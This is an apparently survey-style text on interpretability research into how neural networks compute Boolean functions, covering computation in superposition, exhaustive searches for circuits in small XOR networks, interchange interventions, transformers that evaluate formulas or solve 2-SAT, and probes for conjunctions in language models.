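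Accordingly, the network trained with L2 learned half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. The network trained with L4 learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half. Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto the neurons of another input's code, the network always responded as if the other input were active.

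This is good evidence that the network shares neurons among functions, but the particular codes seem to matter little. A hand-designed code with only three adjustable numbers came within 12% of the trained network's loss. Random codes had at most about twice the trained network's loss.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared L2 and L4 in 400 small networks. Interference between linearly read features was 18.6 to 32.3 times the theoretical minimum with L2 and almost exactly at the minimum with L4. But random directions also reached the minimum, so low interference alone isn't evidence that training arranged the directions. Training with L4 did increase the number of features that can be active while linear recovery is still guaranteed, but its advantage over an untrained code fell from 42% to 18% as the networks grew to 400 neurons.

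The results are less contradictory than the titles suggest. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote the original study, the critique and the L4 study, and the L4 study confirms that L2 training fails without the leaks. It is still unclear how far the L4 result extends to other tasks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that their codes resemble the sparse construction for universal-AND, but their network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs, not ANDs.

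They credit Gibson (2026) with the first toy model in which computation in superposition arose through training. Gibson's network has to identify which inputs are active and output a fixed value for each, regardless of the input's size. It also learns two-valued codes. Whether it was first depends on the definition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had already used a toy model to study computing absolute values in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues define computation in superposition as implementing more non-linear functions than the network has non-linear units, when inputs are sparse. Newgas's 2025 network, which computes 4,950 ANDs with 1,000 neurons, would also meet that definition, although a random first layer can support a similar readout.

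## Small Boolean networks searched exhaustively with interventions

Studies of trained networks usually test one or a few explanations and rarely report how many others would have passed the same test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computes a ⊕ b without error. A weighted sum of a and b with a cut-off cannot compute XOR, so the network has to compute something else first. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests can identify this intermediate computation, and found that more than 45,000 explanations passed.

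They define an explanation as an algorithm made of logic gates, together with a location in the network for each gate's value. Two explanations are incompatible if they describe different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second condition makes the definition of incompatibility broad, because it covers explanations that have the same logic.

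### Two search strategies

The first strategy finds a subnetwork that computes the function by itself, usually called a circuit, and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues kept some of the neurons and connections, removed the rest, and ran what was left. If it still computed XOR perfectly, they looked for a logic gate to match the activations of each remaining neuron.

The second strategy starts with a formula, such as (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b), and searches for one group of neurons that carries a ∨ b and another that carries a ∧ b. A group passes if its interchange intervention accuracy, described in the section on tests, is 100%.

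### Consistent mappings

To interpret a neuron as a logic gate, one has to decide which of its activations count as true and which as false. A mapping specifies this for every neuron in the subnetwork. It is consistent if, for each gate, converting the activations that feed into the neuron to 0s and 1s and then applying the gate always gives the same value as computing the neuron's activation and then converting it.

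A small hand-built network shows why several mappings can be consistent. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(a − b + 1/2) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a + 1/2),

and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.25.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | false |
| 01 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | true |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | true |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | false |

Each hidden neuron has three different activations, so the cut-off between false and true can go in two places. With a cut-off of 1 for both neurons, h₁ is a ∧ ¬b, h₂ is ¬a ∧ b, and the output neuron computes their OR. With a cut-off of 0.25 for both, h₁ is a ∨ ¬b, h₂ is ¬a ∨ b, and the output neuron computes their NAND. Both mappings are consistent on all four inputs. Using a different cut-off for each neuron fails, because two inputs with different outputs would then have the same truth values for h₁ and h₂.

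Since a ∨ ¬b is the negation of ¬a ∧ b, the two mappings contain the same two subexpressions apart from negation, but assign them to opposite neurons. An interchange intervention can show which mapping is right. If we run the network on 01 and replace h₁ with its value from a run on 10, the sum is 3 and the output is "true". The first mapping predicts this, because both of its ANDs are now true. The second predicts "false". When we swap h₁ in this way for all 16 pairs of base and source, the first mapping predicts the output correctly every time and the second only 6 times.

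### Two formulas for XOR in one network

Interchange interventions can also accept two formulas with different subexpressions. Take a network whose first hidden layer copies a and b and adds a third neuron, m = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its second hidden layer has two neurons,

p = ReLU(a − m) and q = ReLU(b − m),

and the output is "true" when p + q is above 0.5.

| a, b | m | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
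| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | true |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |

The formula (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) fits the second layer, with a ∧ ¬b in p and ¬a ∧ b in q. Swapping either neuron's value always has the predicted effect, since the output is true whenever p or q is 1.

The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b) fits the first layer. We assign a ∨ b to the two copying neurons together and a ∧ b to m. If we run the network on 11 and replace m with its value on 00, p and q both become 1 and the output is "true". The formula predicts the same output, because a ∨ b is still true and a ∧ b is now false. All other swaps of m, or of the two copying neurons together, also match the formula. Both formulas therefore have 100% accuracy in the same network, although they share no intermediate term.

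Méloux and colleagues tested these two formulas on their trained XOR network and also found perfect locations for both.

Neuron by neuron, the hand-built network computes (a ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)) ∨ (b ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)). Each of the two formulas correctly summarizes this computation but skips one of the layers, so two explanations can be incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition without either being false. However, the evidence for a ∨ b is weak because the neurons assigned to it only store a and b. Geiger and colleagues' check, which swaps one variable alone inside the group, would expose this.

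### How many explanations passed

For the trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues report these totals:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per subnetwork, on average | 535.8 |
| Consistent interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Formulas for XOR with at most three levels of gates | 56 |
| Formulas tested on this network | 2, both of which passed |
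| Perfect locations for the two formulas | 159 |

The tests rejected all but 85 of the 262,144 subnetworks that can be made by keeping or removing each of the network's 18 connections. There are far more interpretations than passing subnetworks because the choices for each neuron multiply. The four inputs give each neuron up to four different activations, and so up to three possible cut-offs, which makes up to 729 combinations for six neurons before the consistency test removes any. The total is an undercount in one respect, because the search didn't consider gates whose value is spread over several neurons.

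Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on single two-input gates, with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect locations for formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which no explanation passed. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the search covered only subnetworks that left out more than 30% of the components.

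A larger network may have more working subnetworks mainly because it has spare neurons, so it doesn't necessarily contain more algorithms. If r neurons all carry the same value and any one of them is enough to produce the right output, then every non-empty subset of them works. That makes 2ʳ − 1 subnetworks, or 3 for two neurons and 31 for five.

The experiments with several tasks fit this explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates of the same two inputs at once. The number of explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, perhaps because networks computing more gates have fewer spare neurons, and did not change significantly after that. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, found that wider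 hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

Changing the training data didn't remove the ambiguity either. Adding random noise to the 0s and 1s of the inputs had no significant effect on the search that starts from formulas. In the search that starts from subnetworks, it lowered the number of perfect subnetworks but raised the total number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also varied the small, non-zero error at which training stopped, in case the ambiguity came from imperfect networks. They concluded that better training might reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to remove the ambiguity by itself.

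They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of 3. They searched only the small layers and found 3,209 subnetworks that preserved the behaviour. Each is also a valid subnetwork of the whole network if the earlier layers are kept intact, so greater size alone doesn't make explanations unique. They counted these subnetworks but did not assign logic gates to them.

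### Ambiguity from logic and ambiguity from tests

Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable because equivalent formulas can have different subexpressions. The two formulas for XOR in the first section share only the variables and the final answer, so XOR has no intermediate term that every correct network must compute. We therefore have to choose a formula before we can ask whether a network represents its subexpressions.

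However, the activations can rule out some formulas at a particular layer. In the second layer of the hand-built network with p and q, the inputs 00 and 11 produce the same activation, (0, 0), so no probe of that layer can decode a ∨ b or a ∧ b. But a ∧ ¬b and ¬a ∧ b each have their own neuron, so of the two formulas for XOR, only (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) describes this layer.

Other ambiguity comes from tests that are too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is A ∨ B. Suppose we test a circuit by setting every node outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, and we can't choose between them with any rule that treats A and B alike.

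Further interventions resolve the tie. If X is false and we set A to true, the real system outputs "true". The circuit with only B predicts "false" because it does not include A. Setting B to true rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. In this case the system has one correct description, which the first test could not identify.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination. Underspecification means that many models fit the evidence, as when many probes fit the same labels, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination means that the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to use more varied interventions. We can easily choose the right intervention for A and B because we know how the system works. In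 larger networks, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

Standard interventions can identify different components in the same system. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a chain where every step is necessary, corrupting one component at a time identifies all of them, while restoring one at a time in a corrupted run identifies only the output. Two studies may therefore disagree about which components belong to a circuit only because they used different methods.

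Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as separate if they use different formulas, place the same formula in different neurons, or differ only in where they put a cut-off. We therefore can't conclude from the 45,543 interpretations that the XOR network is compatible with anything like that many different algorithms.

### Groups of neurons and linear directions

The exhaustive searches assigned subexpressions to neurons, not to directions. The search that starts from formulas gave each intermediate term its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. The other search gave each gate a single neuron. Directions can share neurons, so the counts from these searches don't directly apply to directions.

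Directions are in one respect less ambiguous than groups of neurons. If two neurons both copy a ∧ b, three non-empty groups of neurons carry it, but the activation changes only along (1, 1). The code that Adler and colleagues found for x₃ ∧ x₁₁ covers six neurons. Several subsets of those six might be enough to read the clause, and an exhaustive search would list them separately, but they would all be parts of one direction. The probe's weights are still ambiguous, since (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) all read a ∧ b perfectly from the two copies.

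In another respect, directions allow more explanations. In the first layer of the hand-built network with m, no neuron carries a ∧ ¬b, but a − m equals it on every input. To give the base input the source's value of a ∧ ¬b, we can add the source's a − m minus the base's to the neuron that copies a. This gives p its value from the source and leaves q unchanged. For example, if the base is 11 and the source is 10, the copy of a rises from 1 to 2, p becomes 1 and the output is "true", which matches (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) with a ∧ ¬b set to true. A similar swap works for ¬a ∧ b.

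Both formulas therefore pass in the same layer, one with groups of neurons and the other with directions. A linear probe can't distinguish them either. The layer's four activations are in general position in three dimensions, so a probe can decode all 16 functions of a and b. The swap needs a general linear map instead of a rotation, because it reads the value along one direction and writes it along another. If non-linear maps were also allowed, almost any formula would pass, as Sutter and colleagues show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

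Méloux and colleagues could list every group of neurons, but nobody can list every direction because there are infinitely many. A researcher could instead run distributed alignment search on each intermediate term of all 56 formulas for XOR, in every layer of a trained network and of a random one. This would show whether the direction for one term works better than the directions for rival terms or only equally well.

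### Redundant circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) later found similar ambiguity in large language models. Circuits that performed well on the same task had little overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. One circuit had only three connections, none of which was individually indispensable. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that superposition naturally produces such circuits, which seems plausible given the redundant codes in Adler and colleagues' networks.

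Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive search to pretrained language models by limiting it to the 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The models answered questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. While a model processed the full question, copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the first step's question often made it prefer the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. Fewer neurons were usually enough. In some question chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This happened in 3 of the 10 chains where copying all 12 neurons changed the preference for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores of the two answers and did not check them against the text the models generated.

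A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how much the choice of intervention matters. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they couldn't have carried much information about any particular one, although the zeroing result would normally count as good evidence that they held relevant information. This is a reason to test a supposed clause direction in a Boolean network by swapping in activations from real inputs instead of setting it to zero.

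### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a network, but they accept that non-uniqueness is a problem if the goal is to understand it. Whether uniqueness matters for control depends on what the researcher wants to control. The two mappings of h₁ and h₂ predict ordinary outputs equally well, but one of them is wrong about 10 of the 16 swaps, so a researcher who used it to edit the network would often get the opposite of the intended result. Each of the two formulas for the network with m, p and q correctly predicts every intervention on its own variables, so a researcher could safely use either.

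A second reply is to use stricter criteria, or several at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that an algorithm should apply to an open-ended range of inputs as well as match interventions. It adds that researchers' tendency to look for simple, general algorithms may be justified, because a system that learns to generalise may rely on similar principles. Neither idea helps much with XOR. Its truth table has only four rows, so there are no new combinations of values to generalise to. The two formulas are about equally simple, and which one is simpler depends on whether NOT counts as a gate. Larger formulas would be a better test, because a researcher could find the subexpressions on some combinations of values and check them on others.

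Adding criteria may also rule out every explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task, and tests this on six tasks, including Boolean logic. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent but not specific. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but only a small part of each circuit recurred across examples.

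Another option is to count equivalent explanations as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat all circuits that share an interpretation as a single class, and give conditions for two interpretations to be equivalent, based on how similar the models' representations are. For the XOR network, this grouping would probably combine many explanations that differ only in spare neurons. It would still treat (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) and (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b) as different algorithms, unless the definition of equivalence ignored intermediate terms.

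When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For a network trained on (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), which is equivalent to (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d), this means testing the four ORs as carefully as the two ANDs. If the ANDs pass in a given layer and the ORs fail, the researcher has evidence for the first formula over the second at that layer. If all six pass, the researcher can report that the layer supports both formulas, but not that the network computes the one it was trained on.

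## Transformers that read formulas as text

The first section proposed looking in these transformers for a reusable direction that means "the part that ends here is true". This is a stronger claim than saying there is a direction for one fixed clause, because the same direction has to work for ANDs and ORs, at every position in the text and at every depth of nesting. A probe could memorise the shortest parts, because there are only eight ANDs and ORs of two truth values. But 128 formulas join two of those eight with another AND or OR, and 32,768 join two of the 128, so a convincing test would fit the probe on short parts and try it on longer ones.

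The way a formula is written also affects where a model can store the value of each subexpression. In many language models, the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so a subexpression's value isn't available before the subexpression ends. Several subexpressions can also end at the same symbol. If operators come first, (T ∧ T) ∨ (F ∧ T) becomes ∨ ∧ T T ∧ F T. The last T ends both the second conjunction, which is false, and the whole formula, which is true, so a single direction can't store both values at that position.

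The baselines change as well. Suppose a coin toss decides each variable's truth value and each operator. By symmetry, a part of any depth is true half of the time, but an AND of two parts is true a quarter of the time and an OR three quarters. A probe that detects only which operator joins the two parts can therefore predict the value of the whole with 75% accuracy. Now suppose the activation also includes the values l and r of the two operands, and let o be 1 for OR and 0 for AND. The part is true exactly when l + r + o is at least 2, so its value is the majority of the three. As the table of baselines showed, a linear probe can decode a majority perfectly from its three inputs and explain 3/4 of its variance. A probe could therefore reach perfect accuracy even if the network has only gathered the operator and the operands' values in one activation, without computing the value of the part.

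### A looped transformer that evaluates any formula

The construction in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* has such a direction. It evaluates variable-free formulas written in postfix notation, where each operator follows its two operands. The example becomes T T ∧ F T ∧ ∨. Each subexpression ends at a different symbol, so each position has to store only one value.

The activation at each position has four slots, for a truth value, the type of operator, and pointers to the left and right operands. The right operand always ends just before the operator. The left operand ends at the last earlier position with the same count as the operator, where the count is the number of truth values so far minus the number of operators so far. In the example, the counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, so the left operand of the final ∨, whose count is 1, ends at position 3. A fixed number of layers fills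 in the pointers, and then the network runs another group of layers repeatedly. In each loop, the network computes the value of every operator whose operands both have values.

| Position | Symbol | Operands | Before the loops | After loop 1 | After loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | | true | true | true |
| 2 | T | | true | true | true |
| 3 | ∧ | 1, 2 | unknown | true | true |
| 4 | F | | false | false | false |
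| 5 | T | | true | true | true |
| 6 | ∧ | 4, 5 | unknown | false | false |
| 7 | ∨ | 3, 6 | unknown | unknown | true |

A formula can also be a long chain, with each operator inside the next. Evaluating each operator only after both its operands are known would then take one loop per operator. But one known operand is enough to simplify an operator: x ∨ T is true whatever x is, and x ∧ T is just x. The construction uses a parallel algorithm that Rytter published in 1985, which exploits this to halve the unresolved depth in each loop. The number of loops therefore grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length, so a chain of 1,000 operators needs on the order of ten loops.

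The value slot is the kind of direction in question because it has the same meaning at every operator. It would also pass an intervention test. If we set the slot at position 3 to false after the first loop, the final ∨ would have two false operands and the answer would change.

Other constructions store the values differently. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) builds a network for one fixed formula and gives each subformula its own column in the table of activations, much like the fixed clauses of earlier sections. The network in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) repeatedly replaces each part of the formula that is ready for evaluation with its value. A small lookup network takes the operator and the two truth values as an unordered collection and returns the code for the resulting symbol, so a computed "true" has the same code as a "true" in the original text.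 Because the replaced parts are gone, probing only the last loop would miss most of the subexpressions.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* also reports the accuracy of trained networks, taking the best of five runs for each design. On postfix formulas, ordinary transformers reached 67% and looped ones 75%. On formulas in the usual notation, with operators between their operands, they reached 80% and 78% respectively. The construction would score 100% on postfix formulas, so the trained networks didn't learn it reliably. Guessing from the last operator would also score 75% on coin-toss formulas, although the study may have sampled its formulas differently.

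A prompt can supply the pointers that the looped transformer has to compute. In the prompt from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* described in the first section, each operator comes with its own number and the numbers of its operands, so "[0, 1] 2 AND" means that part 2 is the AND of parts 0 and 1.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a trained network in this area, though for a slightly different task. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, in which the network has to decide whether any assignment of truth values makes a formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of two literals, such as (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments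 to check. Half of the two million formulas had a solution. The trained network was right on 99.76% of new formulas.

In a transformer layer, attention heads copy information between positions, with weights that set how much comes from each, and a small network of ReLU neurons then processes each position separately. In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attended mainly to itself and to the first literal, which suggests that the layer collects each clause at its second literal. In the second layer, attention focused on those positions and passed the clauses to the last position, where the transformer gives its answer.

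The decision depends on the second layer's neurons at that last position. Only 34 of the 512 neurons had a meaningful effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues found that each of the 34 responds to formulas that are true under particular assignments. For example, a neuron might fire if the formula is true when x₀, x₁ and x₄ are true and the other variables are false. If any one of these neurons is highly active, the network answers "satisfiable", so the output acts as an OR over the neurons. The network has learned to solve 2-SAT by brute force, testing the possible assignments in parallel.

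Many neurons respond to several of the 32 assignments, and some assignments lower a neuron's activation. Palumbo and colleagues therefore compared two descriptions of each neuron, a simple OR over assignments and a decision tree that can also express exceptions.

### The axioms and their scores

Palumbo and colleagues state four axioms for checking their account. The checks require a translation from activations to symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another from symbols back to typical activations. The first two axioms require equivalence, meaning that the translated activations match the symbols the account predicts. The other two require replaceability, meaning that replacing part of the network with the account's prediction leaves the answer unchanged. Each requirement applies both to single steps and to all steps up to a given point, because small errors can add up.

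The table gives the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals for the share of formulas that violate each requirement. The figures for these parts of the network were the same whether the check covered one step or all steps up to that point.

| Part of the account | Wrong internal state | Changed answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First layer collects the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons test assignments, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
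| Neurons test assignments, as simple ORs | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The first layer's clauses matched perfectly on the test set if we ignore the order of the two literals. The 18.2% error rate for the neurons counts a prediction as wrong if it misses any of the 34, so the error for a typical neuron is much lower. It would be about 0.6% if errors were independent.

The simple ORs predict the neurons worse than the decision trees do but preserve the network's answer better, probably because a description can score well on replaceability by solving 2-SAT correctly, even if the network solves it differently. The network is wrong on about 0.24% of formulas, so a description that was always right would give a different answer from the network on about 0.24% of them, and the simple ORs come close to this rate. The neurons' replacement values also had to be large. Palumbo and colleagues counted any activation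 above 0.5 as active but set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 24.9% of answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple ORs.

The result for subexpressions is limited, because the first layer stores which clause is present, not whether it is true. A clause has a truth value only under a particular assignment. The neurons respond to the truth values of the whole formula. Each clause that is false under a given assignment could lower a neuron's input, so that the neuron fires only when the formula contains no such clause. This would require a direction in the clause activations for "false under this assignment", but Palumbo and colleagues didn't trace this step.

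A probe couldn't settle the question. Five variables give ten literals, and so at most 55 different clauses, ignoring order. The activations have 128 dimensions, so a linear probe could decode any labelling of the clauses if their typical activations are linearly independent, as in the wide layers discussed in the section on baselines. The researcher would have to change the activation along the proposed direction and check whether the neuron for that assignment responds.

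### Reading intermediate layers with the decoder

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer's decoder to examine the layers of its encoder. The encoder reads a formula, and the decoder writes an assignment that makes the formula true. The decoder normally receives the output of the encoder's sixth and last layer. DecoderLens gives it the output of an earlier layer instead, with no additional training, and the researcher reads what the decoder writes.

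The formulas had up to five variables and included XOR, and the full network was right on 93% of new ones. When the decoder received one of the first two layers, its answers were no better than chance, which was 29% because many assignments satisfy a typical formula. From the third layer it could solve simple ANDs of literals, but not formulas with XOR. It seemed to treat each variable separately, setting it to false if it appeared with a negation and to true otherwise. The answers for two of the formulas show how this changed in later layers:

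| Layer given to the decoder | ¬d ⊕ ¬a | b ⊕ (b ∧ a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b and d false (wrong) | a and b true, e false (wrong) |
| 4 | a false, d true (right) | a and b true (wrong) |
| 5 | a false, d true (right) | a false, b true (right) |

To test this on more formulas, Langedijk and colleagues examined ANDs of two XORs. From the third layer, the decoder gave such a variable-by-variable answer for at least one of the XORs in 87% of cases and for both in 53%. The largest improvement came at the fourth layer, although formulas with one XOR inside another remained difficult. The last two layers often only removed variables that the solution didn't need.

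These are readable outputs, so they don't identify a direction for any subexpression. They also depend on a decoder that was trained to read only the last layer, so the third layer may already contain information about XORs in a form that the decoder can't use. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the method doesn't show where in a layer, or how, the network solves a subtask. The results suggest that single literals come first and combinations later, an order that probes could test.

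### Rules, facts and questions

In *A Implies B* (2024), the formulas are rules in short reasoning problems. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the value of C. The model has to begin its answer with the fact that settles the question, here "A is true". The study examined three pretrained language models and a small transformer trained only on such problems.

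The small transformer, which had three layers of three attention heads each and no ReLU neurons, perfectly solved a version with longer chains of rules. The clearest direction in the network signals to the last layer whether the question is about the rule with "and" or "or" or about the plain chain of implications. The estimate of this direction is the average of the second layer's attention output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain. Subtracting it on other plain questions made the network answer as if they were about the "and" or "or" rule. Adding it on questions about that rule shifted over 95% of the last layer's attention to the question, as happens for plain questions, but over 90% of the answers were still wrong for the plain chain. The direction therefore controls which kind of question the network answers but doesn't encode the answer.

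Linear probes on the second layer decoded whether the rule contained "and" or "or" with over 98% accuracy. Replacing the second layer's activation with the one from the same problem with the other operator lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 71%, so the network uses this information. If this activation were the only source of the operator, we would expect about 50%, because either fact is an acceptable answer when both have the same value. The network therefore probably also gets the operator from elsewhere.

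When the question was about the plain chain, a probe on the second layer decoded the answer with over 97% accuracy. When the question was about the other rule, no probe on any layer decoded the plain chain's answer with more than 33% accuracy, roughly the rate for guessing among the three stated facts. The network apparently computes only the answers the question depends on, so a subexpression may lack a direction on inputs where the question doesn't depend on it.

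None of these results identifies a direction for "A or B is true". The network doesn't need one to produce the first word of the answer, because it can look for a true fact among A and B. Once the network had the worked solution up to the last word, a probe on the second layer decoded the final truth value with 100% accuracy. But by then the text already contained the values needed to derive that truth value, and the probe was predicting the next word.

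### The same problem in larger models

The three pretrained models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. They were right on 70%, 83% and 86% of problems, although the two smaller ones saw only the version with "or". In each model, the study found four groups of attention heads that work roughly in sequence:

- Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about.
- Mover heads copy this information to the position where the answer begins.
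- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
- Decision heads attend to the variable that the answer should name.

To find these heads, the study changed the question from C to E, copied individual heads' outputs from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer. It then checked the proposed roles with more specific changes. For example, swapping the order of the two rules changes where the right rule is but not the answer. As predicted, the rule-locating heads were the most sensitive to this swap.

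When the study fixed all but 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B to their outputs for the changed question, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. Without the fact-processing heads it kept only 17%, and without any one of the other groups it preferred the wrong answer. In Gemma-2-27B, the study also found heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer when the operator changes.

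This is causal evidence about attention patterns and where information moves. The study found similar groups of heads in three models, so the result is less likely to be an accident than if it came from one. But the study mostly examined attention and did not analyse the activations in the same way, a limitation stated in the paper. An attention head could look up the fact "A is true" without the model ever representing the value of "A or B".

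### Probes for intermediate steps

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to finding a reusable direction. Its transformers receive facts and rules and have to decide whether a statement follows, without writing out the steps. One simple method, forward chaining, starts from the facts and repeatedly applies the rules to derive new statements. If a transformer does something similar, its activations at each statement in the problem should show whether that statement is provable.

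The study tested this with a probe that wasn't fitted to labels. It rotated each layer's activations to align with those at the output, then applied the network's own answer readout to every position in the problem. The provability of intermediate steps became easier to decode as the networks gained layers, at least for proofs of up to six steps, the longest in training. Because the probe uses the same readout everywhere, it can't memorise each statement separately, so the result is stronger evidence than a fitted probe's score would be. However, it doesn't show that the networks use the information the probe decodes.

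*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on short Boolean formulas and proposed several algorithms the network might be using, each with different intermediate values. It then used an intervention method, distributed alignment search, to look in each layer for a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved like each intermediate value when the activations in it were swapped between inputs. No single algorithm explained the network best at the strictest levels of accuracy. Applying different algorithms to different inputs explained more of the network's behaviour, so a network may compute a subexpression on some formulas and use a different method on others.

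The size of the subspace makes this weaker evidence for a direction. The task has only 64 possible inputs, so the activations at any layer and position span at most 64 dimensions. A 256-dimensional subspace can contain everything that varies between inputs, so swapping it may have the same effect as swapping the whole activation. A single truth value should need only one dimension, so it would be much more informative to repeat the search with a one-dimensional subspace, and on a network with random weights.

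### Logical concepts learned from examples

A model can also learn a formula that appears in neither its training data nor its input. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) gave language models descriptions of labelled objects and asked them to label new ones. The correct labels followed one of 112 hidden rules, of which 34 combined properties with "and", "or", "not" and "xor", as in "blue or a circle". The experiment, adapted from one done with people, measures the models' answers, so it can show that a model behaves as if it had learned a rule, but not how its activations represent the rule.

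A student paper, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), examined the activations of a small Llama 3.1 model on the same kind of task. The model had to label a new object and then state the rule it had used. If one internal representation of the rule produced both answers, changing that representation should sometimes change both the label and the stated rule. The paper copied activations between a run with normal labels and one with perturbed labels, for the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". Many of these interventions changed the label, but none of those also changed the stated rule.

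Two simpler experiments also suggest that the model made up its explanation afterwards. Giving it a different object to label changed the stated rule about 80% of the time, although an unlabelled object provides no new evidence about the rule. Flipping the model's own label before it stated the rule changed the rule about 90% of the time. The interventions covered only two rules with one run each, and the paper suggests that the model may have been too small to label objects and state rules reliably at once. Larger models did better at this in the paper's other tests, but the interventions were not repeated on them.

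The paper also proposes using a version of distributed alignment search to test whether the model represents "yellow xor a circle" as a single operation or builds it from "and", "or" and "not". It reports no results for this experiment.

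## Conjunctions and exclusive-ors in pretrained language models

Researchers can also probe a language model for combinations of properties of ordinary text, with no formula in its training task or prompt. A property such as "this sentence contains the word *not*" then serves as a variable. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In a language model from 2023, linear probes could decode the XOR of every pair of properties he tried, including pairs whose XOR has no plausible use.

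He tested XORs because a probe can usually compute an AND itself from the two variables. His result still applies to conjunctions, because a ∧ b equals (a + b − (a ⊕ b))/2. If a layer has separate directions for a, b and a ⊕ b, a probe can therefore also output the exact value of a ∧ b.

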